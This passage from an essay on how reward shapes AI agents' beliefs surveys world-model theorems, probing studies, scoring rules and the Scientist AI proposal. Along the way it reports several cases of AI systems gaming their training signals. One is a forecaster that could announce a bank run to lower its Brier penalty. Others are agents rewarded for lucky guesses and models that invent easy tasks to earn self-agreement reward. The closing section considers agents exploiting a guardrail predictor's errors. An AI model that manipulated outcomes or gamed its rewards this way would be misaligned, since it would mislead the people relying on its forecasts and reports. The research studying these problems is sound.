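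Suppose the planner has a second goal, under which it gets 4 if the gamble loses. It values the gamble at 3.90, which implies a 97 percent chance of losing. The two probabilities add up to 144 percent, so no world model fits both values. If the method forced the total to be 100 percent, it would return a 24 percent chance of winning, which explains neither value. Solving for each goal separately would be more informative. It would give a 46 percent chance of winning under the first goal and 3 percent under the second, whereas an honest planner would give 10 percent both times. Random errors in the Q-values can also make the probabilities differ between goals, but wishful errors should consistently favour whichever outcome the goal rewards.

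P-learning would give different results for other mistakes. If an agent believed it had a 50 percent chance of winning regardless of its goal, P-learning would return 50 percent each time, and only a comparison with the real odds would reveal the error. If an agent overrated the prize but used the correct odds of winning it, P-learning would return those odds and attribute the error to what the agent expects to happen after it wins.

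P-learning needs Q-values for several goals, but Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent with a single reward function by editing one detail of a situation at a time. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.61 percent of the situations tested, the agent's value function rated having both the diamond and the pickaxe above having either one or neither. A network that only associated diamonds with reward should have raised its estimate even for a diamond out of reach.

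The same agent ended 69 percent of its episodes by walking into lava. Most rewards in the game come only once, and losing health carries a penalty, but dying in lava carried none. The value function gave a negative estimate in 72 percent of the states just before the agent entered the lava, so by this estimate dying was often the better option. The agent stopped walking into lava when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, which showed that the problem was the reward and not a failure to know that lava was deadly.

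### What competent behaviour reveals

An observer who can't see an agent's values can still learn about its world model if the agent does well under many conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that such an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. In *Math for AI Safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) explains the proof using an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works.

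For example, suppose the first treatment cures 40 percent of all patients. The second can cure only patients with a certain gene, and the observer wants to know how often the agent thinks it works on them. The observer varies the share of patients with the gene, tells the agent the share, and watches which treatment it picks. If the agent switches to the second treatment when half the patients have the gene, it is acting as if that treatment cures 80 percent of them, since half of 80 is 40. The full proof repeats this step for one probability after another.

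The theorem has several conditions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function. Otherwise, an early switch to the second treatment might only show that the agent dislikes the first.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the facts that determine its payoff.
- The agent is tested under every local change to the environment, including having some of its observations hidden, and knows which change is in force.
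- Its regret compared with the best possible policy stays below a limit $\delta$ under every change.

The recovered model is exact if $\delta$ is zero, and for small $\delta$ its error grows in proportion to $\delta$. Rare exceptions include environments where two actions are exactly tied.

A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (2025), replaces changes in the environment with a variety of goals. If an agent sees the full state of its world and is good enough at a large set of goals with several steps, an algorithm can recover the world's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. For goals that chain $n$ sub-goals together, the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making the goals four times as long halves the bound. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part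 of the state or act partly at random.

A policy for one goal reveals far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) considered an observer who initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. They proved that learning the best policy for a single reward function gives this observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For a grid the size of FourRooms, with 68 squares and four actions, that is 136 bits. A full model has 18,224 independent probabilities, so the policy gives less than a hundredth of a bit per probability.

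These theorems limit how much wishful thinking can distort a competent agent's choices, because severe distortion would cause high regret under some change or goal. But Levine points out that the first theorem doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does. If the altered reward of Eysenbach and colleagues perfectly cancelled the effect of an overly optimistic world model, an observer would recover the true odds from the agent's behaviour even though its internal model was wrong. Levine adds that without further assumptions, no observer can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone.

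### Does evolution favour truth or payoff?

Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution gave animals perceptions that track payoff instead of truth. *Objects of consciousness* compares a perceived lion to a file icon on a computer desktop. The blue, rectangular icon is useful, but nothing inside the computer looks like it. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) likewise reject the idea that natural selection gave us perceptions that match the structure of the world. Payoffs often don't reflect this structure. An animal can die from too little water or too much, so a sense tuned only to payoff might not distinguish a drought from a flood.

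The group supports this with the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes. In the theorem, two kinds of animal compete for resources. The truth-first animal uses its senses to work out the most likely state of the world, then acts on that estimate. The fitness-first animal uses its senses only to maximise its expected payoff, and it always drives its rival to extinction.

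For example, suppose a pond with a certain smell has a 0.4 probability of being poisoned, 0.3 of being muddy and 0.3 of being clear. Drinking from it is worth 0 if it is poisoned and 10 otherwise. Another source of water is always worth 5. The truth-first animal concludes that the pond is poisoned and goes elsewhere for 5. The fitness-first animal drinks from the pond and gets 6 on average.

The truth-first animal loses because it discards every possibility except the most likely one before it considers the payoffs. An animal that kept all three probabilities and then weighed them by payoff would also drink from the pond and do just as well as the fitness-first one. The theorem therefore shows that an animal can do worse by relying on a crude estimate, not that it would gain by believing the pond is clean because it wants clean water.

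The payoffs in this example are fixed, which also matters. A pond that is too salty to drink can still protect an animal from a fire. If the animal's senses recorded only how good things are to drink, the salty pond would look the same as dry ground. M. D. Berke and colleagues made this reply in 2022, using evolutionary simulations to support their argument that an animal with changing goals but a fixed perceptual system needs perceptions that match the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* similarly concludes that animals' sense of space requires truthful internal models.

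P-learning works for the same reason, since each new goal can separate states that earlier goals did not. But a goal only separates states that differ in ways relevant to it. An animal may need to know how deep a pond is but never what water is made of. Evolved perception could therefore be accurate about depth and distance and still leave out a great deal.

### Beliefs from activations, values from choices

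Researchers can look for a neural network's beliefs in its internal activity instead of inferring them from its choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid described to it in text. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions, each of which the model reasoned about before choosing a direction.

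They trained probes on the model's activity to estimate where it represented itself as being, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. This gives a probability $q(s)$ for each state. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices, to find a value $g$ for each state that would explain the moves. An action is more probable in this model if it leads to a more valuable state. The belief-action gap is the value lost by taking action $a$ instead of the best action under the estimated belief:

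$$R = \max_{a'} E_{q}\big[g(\text{next state after } a')\big] - E_{q}\big[g(\text{next state after } a)\big]$$

The quantity $I$ is how much the agent would gain on average if it learned its true state before acting. $R$ and $I$ make up the agent's expected regret. The table compares the model after reasoning with the same model forced to act without reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
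|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret, $R + I$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the estimated belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Actions matched the estimated beliefs better after reasoning, even though the beliefs had become less certain. On states not used to train the probes, the share of locations the probe identified correctly fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. The model may still have represented its location elsewhere. The probes read the last few words before the answer, where the model may represent its chosen move more clearly than its location.

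The estimated values are also rough. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the gap may come from a change in scale. The value model also describes each state by the network's own activity there, so the estimates of belief and value aren't fully independent.

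Other results support the separation between belief and action more directly. In three cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model during its reasoning to ask for its preferred move and its answers to six questions about its situation. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

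Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning calling its second-choice move correct often changed the model's preference. The preference changed in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. By contrast, pushing the network's activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. The researchers could read information about the decision from this activity, but editing it gave them little control over what the model did.

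An agent with a small belief-action gap may still be engaging in wishful thinking. The planner that gives its gamble an 86 percent chance of yielding a reward of 4 values it at 3.43, well above the safe reward of 1. If it gambles, its gap is zero because the action fits the belief. Okcu and colleagues used one fixed layout, so we can't tell from their data whether the estimated beliefs depend on the rewards. They could test this by moving the goal without changing the model's surroundings, then checking whether the probes' estimates of the model's position shift toward the squares where it would now prefer to be.

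## Training methods that keep beliefs accurate

If the probes' estimates shifted when the goal moved, the designer would know that reward had distorted the model's beliefs, but would still have to change the training that caused the distortion. One option is to train the model's beliefs only on prediction and let reward affect only the choice of action. Another is to reward the model for accurate beliefs. A more drastic option is to build a predictor that has no goals.

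### Estimate first, then choose

Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems, has a classical argument for keeping reward away from beliefs. It applies when the dynamics are linear, the noise in the system and its sensors is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and costs grow with the square of the error and of the effort. A cost is a negative reward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the theorem, known as the separation principle. The best action is

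$$u = -K\hat{x}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the estimate of the state from a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining noisy measurements. The gain $K$ depends on the dynamics and the costs, while the filter depends on the dynamics, the sensors and the noise. The costs don't appear in the filter at all.

Suppose a drone may have drifted sideways from its path. Before measuring, it expects an offset of 0 metres, with a variance of 1. A sensor with the same variance reads 2 metres, so the best estimate is halfway between, at 1 metre, with a remaining variance $P$ of 0.5. The drone then makes one correction $u$. If $x$ is the true offset and $q$ the price of the error that remains, the cost is $\frac{1}{2}q(x+u)^2 + \frac{1}{2}u^2$, which averages

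$$\tfrac{1}{2}q(\hat{x}+u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}qP$$

The last term comes from uncertainty about the offset, and no correction can change it. The best correction is therefore the one the drone would make if it knew that the offset was exactly 1 metre. The drone moves back 0.5 metres if $q = 1$ and 0.75 metres if $q = 3$, but its estimate of the offset is 1 metre in both cases. Similarly, Levine's repaired planner keeps reward out of its forecasts by holding the dynamics fixed.

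### Caution that changes the estimate

The theorem fails for a designer who particularly dislikes expensive outcomes and so minimises

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log E\big[e^{\theta \times \text{cost}}\big]$$

with a positive $\theta$. For small $\theta$, this is roughly the average cost plus $\theta/2$ times its variance. Peter Whittle found the best controller for this problem, and Hammoud, Jordana and Righetti (2021), in *iRiSC*, explain his solution and extend it to nonlinear systems. The controller still settles on one state and acts as if it were true. But it chooses that state by adding a "past stress", which includes how poorly the state fits the data, to a "future stress", which includes the costs that would follow from it. In the drone example, the state it settles on is

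$$\check{x} = \frac{\hat{x}}{1 - \theta P\,\frac{q}{q+1}}$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, this gives 1.14 metres if $q = 1$ and 1.23 metres if $q = 3$, so the estimate fails the payoff-change test. A risk-seeking controller with $\theta = -0.5$ would use 0.89 and 0.84 metres, as if the drone were closer to its path than the evidence suggests. All four figures are averages of the drone's belief after an exponential tilt by cost.

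James (2003), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems*, describes such an estimate as knowledge "tempered by our purpose". It is suitable for choosing a cautious correction, but not for a program that maps where the drone has been. A designer who needs both cautious corrections and an accurate map can run an ordinary Kalman filter alongside the controller. A controller can also be cautious without a tilted estimate. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) sets a limit on risk instead of using the exponential, and its best controller depends on the noise but still uses the ordinary estimate.

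### What separate training doesn't protect

The separation principle also assumes that actions can't affect how uncertain the controller will be later. Control theorists call this influence a dual effect, and *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) cites a result that acting on the best estimate as if it were true is optimal only when there is no dual effect. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) shows how badly separation can fail when actions change what the sensors measure. In one example, an input adds to the cost and doesn't affect the state. A controller designed by the separation principle never uses this input, because the design ignores how the input could improve the measurements. The controller is left with almost no information about the state, and if the system is unstable, the costs grow exponentially. The paper proves that the separated controller can even be a local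 maximum of the cost, so any small change to the controller would lower the cost.

A learning agent has the same problem. The agent in the casino gave up on a loose slot machine after one play paid nothing. Its beliefs fitted all its data, but reward had determined which data it collected. Kumar and Becker's vanishing bonus addresses this by making the agent gather more evidence.

Reward can also affect beliefs through shared parts of a neural network. Suppose a network uses one internal number both as its probability that the machine is loose and as the input to its policy. If pulling happens to yield high reward, training can make pulls more frequent by changing the policy's threshold or by raising the shared number, and raising the number also changes the forecast. A designer can prevent this by blocking reward-based updates to the shared layers. Those layers then learn only from prediction,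 but their training data still depends on the policy's actions.

### Paying for an accurate report

A designer can instead reward accuracy. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the reported probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It charges a penalty of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose true belief is $q$ expects a penalty of

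$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when $p = q$. At a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1 has one of 0.30. A rule that set the reward equal to the probability the report gave to the actual outcome wouldn't be proper. At the same belief, the average reward would be 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1.

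If the forecaster also receives a side payment of 0.2 per unit of reported probability, perhaps because the people grading the forecasts like confidence, the forecaster maximises $0.2p - (p - 0.7)^2$, and the best report rises from 0.7 to 0.8. This increase of 0.1 is half of the side payment and would be the same at a belief of 0.3. Making the accuracy payment ten times as large would reduce the distortion to 0.01. By contrast, a bonus paid when the event happens adds the same amount to the expected payoff of every report, so it gives the forecaster no reason to misreport, unless the forecaster is risk-averse and wants to hedge, as Barron's participants could.

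The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that language models are already trained on this score when they learn to predict text. It makes their forecasts of the next word honest, but these are forecasts of what people will write, which may be false.

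### Rewarding what the evidence supports

Many agents learn from a reward for a correct final answer, whether or not they had good grounds for it. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects agents that must gather evidence. In one task, an agent looks for a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. After it has lifted two cups, the cylinder could still be under cup 2 or cup 4. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still considers possible. Untrained models often listed both cups and then guessed. Across three models and three sets of tasks, they answered on 3 to 68 percent of the turns when their evidence was insufficient and their list still had several answers.

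When the agent has narrowed the answer to cup 2 or cup 4, a reward for correct answers gives full marks to a lucky guess of "cup 4". On average, the reward still favours lifting another cup, since a guess is right only half of the time and one more lift reveals the answer. But training uses a limited number of episodes, and in any one of them a lucky guess can get as much reward as checking. Having a judge who knows the answer grade the agent's list of possible answers doesn't solve this. If the judge scores the share of listed answers that are true, "cup 2 or cup 4" always gets 1/2, while "cup 4" gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, so an agent that claims false certainty gets the same average score as one that gives the honest list.

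Sin and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), which compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence instead of the answer. The simulator contains the rules that link the hidden answer to the observations, so it can use Bayes' rule to compute the exact posterior at every step. A teacher program uses this posterior to plan ahead, and the agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose it. With two cups left, the reward is about 0 for lifting either one and −7.42 for answering, whether or not the answer is right.

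The table gives the average accuracy over the three models and three sets of tasks, two of which never appeared in training. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a value function.

| Training | What earned reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.6% |
| None, but lists possible answers | – | 29.4% |
| GRPO | Correct final answer | 24.6% |
| PPO | Correct final answer | 20.5% |
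| PPO with a judge | Correct final answer and true claims | 33.5% |
| RLVB | Actions that fit the evidence | 42.7% |

The agents improved mainly because they stopped guessing. After RLVB, when the evidence was insufficient and they still listed several possible answers, they answered on at most 2.2 percent of turns. Their beliefs didn't become consistently more accurate. On one of the unfamiliar sets of tasks, all three models listed exactly the answers that the evidence allowed less often than before, by 5 to 8 percentage points. On the games used for training, the accuracy of their answers rose by about 18 points. Answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, but answering less accurately at the same level of evidence subtracted 8.5.

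In these runs, training changed the agent's lists even though the reward never depended on them. Each update changes the probability of everything the agent wrote on that turn, so rewarding the action also trains the agent's stated beliefs.

Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the lists directly. In otherwise matching runs with one model, this raised the share of exact lists on the training games from 39 to 57 percent, but accuracy hardly changed on those games and fell on the other two sets of tasks. With the extra reward, the model relied too much on its lists. When it listed a single answer although the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent without the extra reward.

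RLVB requires a task whose rules are known well enough to compute the posterior. The tasks also don't test for wishful thinking, because no correct answer is worth more than another. An experimenter could make finding the cylinder under cup 4 more valuable than finding it under cup 2, then check whether the agent drops cup 2 from its lists too early.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) uses a simpler reward that needs only an answer key. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. A model that is right with probability $q$ earns $2q - 1$ on average by answering, so it should answer only if $q$ is above 0.5. If "I don't know" also earned −1, the model would do best to always guess.

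They compared these two rewards using GRPO. If one attempt at a question is wrong and another is "I don't know", the two-valued reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. The three-valued reward scores "I don't know" higher. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, answered with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
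|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With the three-valued reward, the model's rate of correct answers was 7.8 points lower than with the two-valued one, and its rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. The model therefore seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But the three-valued reward is a very coarse scoring rule, since it gives a model no reason to distinguish a confidence of 0.55 from one of 0.95. Unlike RLVB, it also still gives credit for individual lucky guesses and relies on the penalty for unlucky ones to balance them out.

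Training needs an outside standard to keep a model's beliefs accurate. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) instead rewarded models for agreeing with themselves. A model invented a task and judged eight times whether it could do it, and its reward was the share of those judgments that matched the majority. A model that was consistently wrong would therefore have earned the full reward. Performance on a separate test of recognising unanswerable questions improved, but the models also learned to invent tasks that were too easy or too complicated, because these produced agreement, and the researchers had to filter them out.

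### Forecasts that change the event

Proper scoring rules have a weakness when a forecast can affect the event. If the event has probability $q$, an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A forecaster predicting the weather can't change $q$, but one who can influence the event can reduce the expected penalty by making the event more predictable.

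Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the prediction. If the AI reports a probability $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

A report is honest if it is still correct after people have read it, so that $f(p) = p$. This holds at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. None of these has the lowest expected penalty:

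| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

An AI that cared only about its score would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make one very likely. It could do this without wanting the bank to fail or holding a false belief about what would happen. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward a dishonest report in some situations, even when only one honest report exists. In their simulations with the quadratic (Brier) score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

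For yes/no questions, a designer can choose a scoring rule under which the highest-scoring report is as close to honest as desired, provided the forecaster's influence on the outcome is limited. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes/no forecasts with audits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors.

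Training can also ignore the forecaster's influence on the event. The developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and fits the next forecast to that frequency as if the forecast had not affected it. In the bank example, a first forecast below 0.6 then leads to 0.1, and one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. Both are honest forecasts, but a bank run is probable under one of them, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the other.

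### Predictors without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues also want a forecaster that does not pursue a high score. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a system that uses the theories to give probabilities for answers to questions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goals and the means to act. The design aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two.

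*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to keep reward out of a predictor's training. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset and a prior, and the consequences of its answers may never affect its training. Developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts turn out in use. If they later record such outcomes, they may use them only as ordinary data for a new training run. The target posterior contains no payoffs, so a predictor that matched it exactly would pass the payoff-change test.

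The training data also need preparation, because people's writing reflects their goals. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company said so, while whether the product is safe remains a separate, hidden variable. During training, the predictor has to include the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues hope that it will then learn about the world instead of imitating what people say.

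*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the organisation developing the idea, compares a self-interested forecaster to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The proposed predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing its answers, but it treats publication as an outside intervention. If several honest forecasts are possible, as in the bank example, ordinary code selects one using rules that people can inspect. The same code can withhold an answer. If someone asks whether a recipe would produce a toxin, the predictor also estimates how much publishing the answer would raise the chance of harm, and the code returns nothing if the increase is too large.

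Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

The paper groups all the predictors that random initialisation could produce by how well they meet the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most $R$ times $C$, so if $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, it would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards such errors. But it doesn't measure either number, and it sets requirements for a system without giving a finished algorithm.

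### Whether the goals stay out

A common objection is that predictors and agents aren't so different. Raymond D, a commenter on the 2025 proposal, points out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone calls its outputs "moves". He also expects a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thinks mismatches between its world model and reality could act like persistent goals.

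Another participant in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replied that agency depends on how a system is trained. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years learns to push the world towards certain outcomes. A system trained only on the accuracy of its answers has much less incentive to do so, and its answers don't depend on what people will do with them. Raymond D agreed that training only on accuracy makes agency less likely, but doubted that the safeguards would hold once systems had superhuman ability. A further comment was that a predictor without goals might need more computing power to become equally capable, and that the extra power might bring agency back.

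Bengio and colleagues concede that a goal could be encoded in parts of the network that its explanations don't express. They reply that such a goal would have to produce many coordinated errors to do serious harm, so the argument again depends on $R$ and $C$. Their bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate answers.

Many customers want agents rather than predictors. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a predictor without goals could first serve as a better guardrail for the agents that companies already build. But an agent trained on reward might learn to find harmful actions that the predictor mistakenly rates as safe. Even if reward had no influence on the predictor's beliefs, it would still determine which of the predictor's mistakes mattered. Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of questions designed to exploit the predictor's errors to future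 work.
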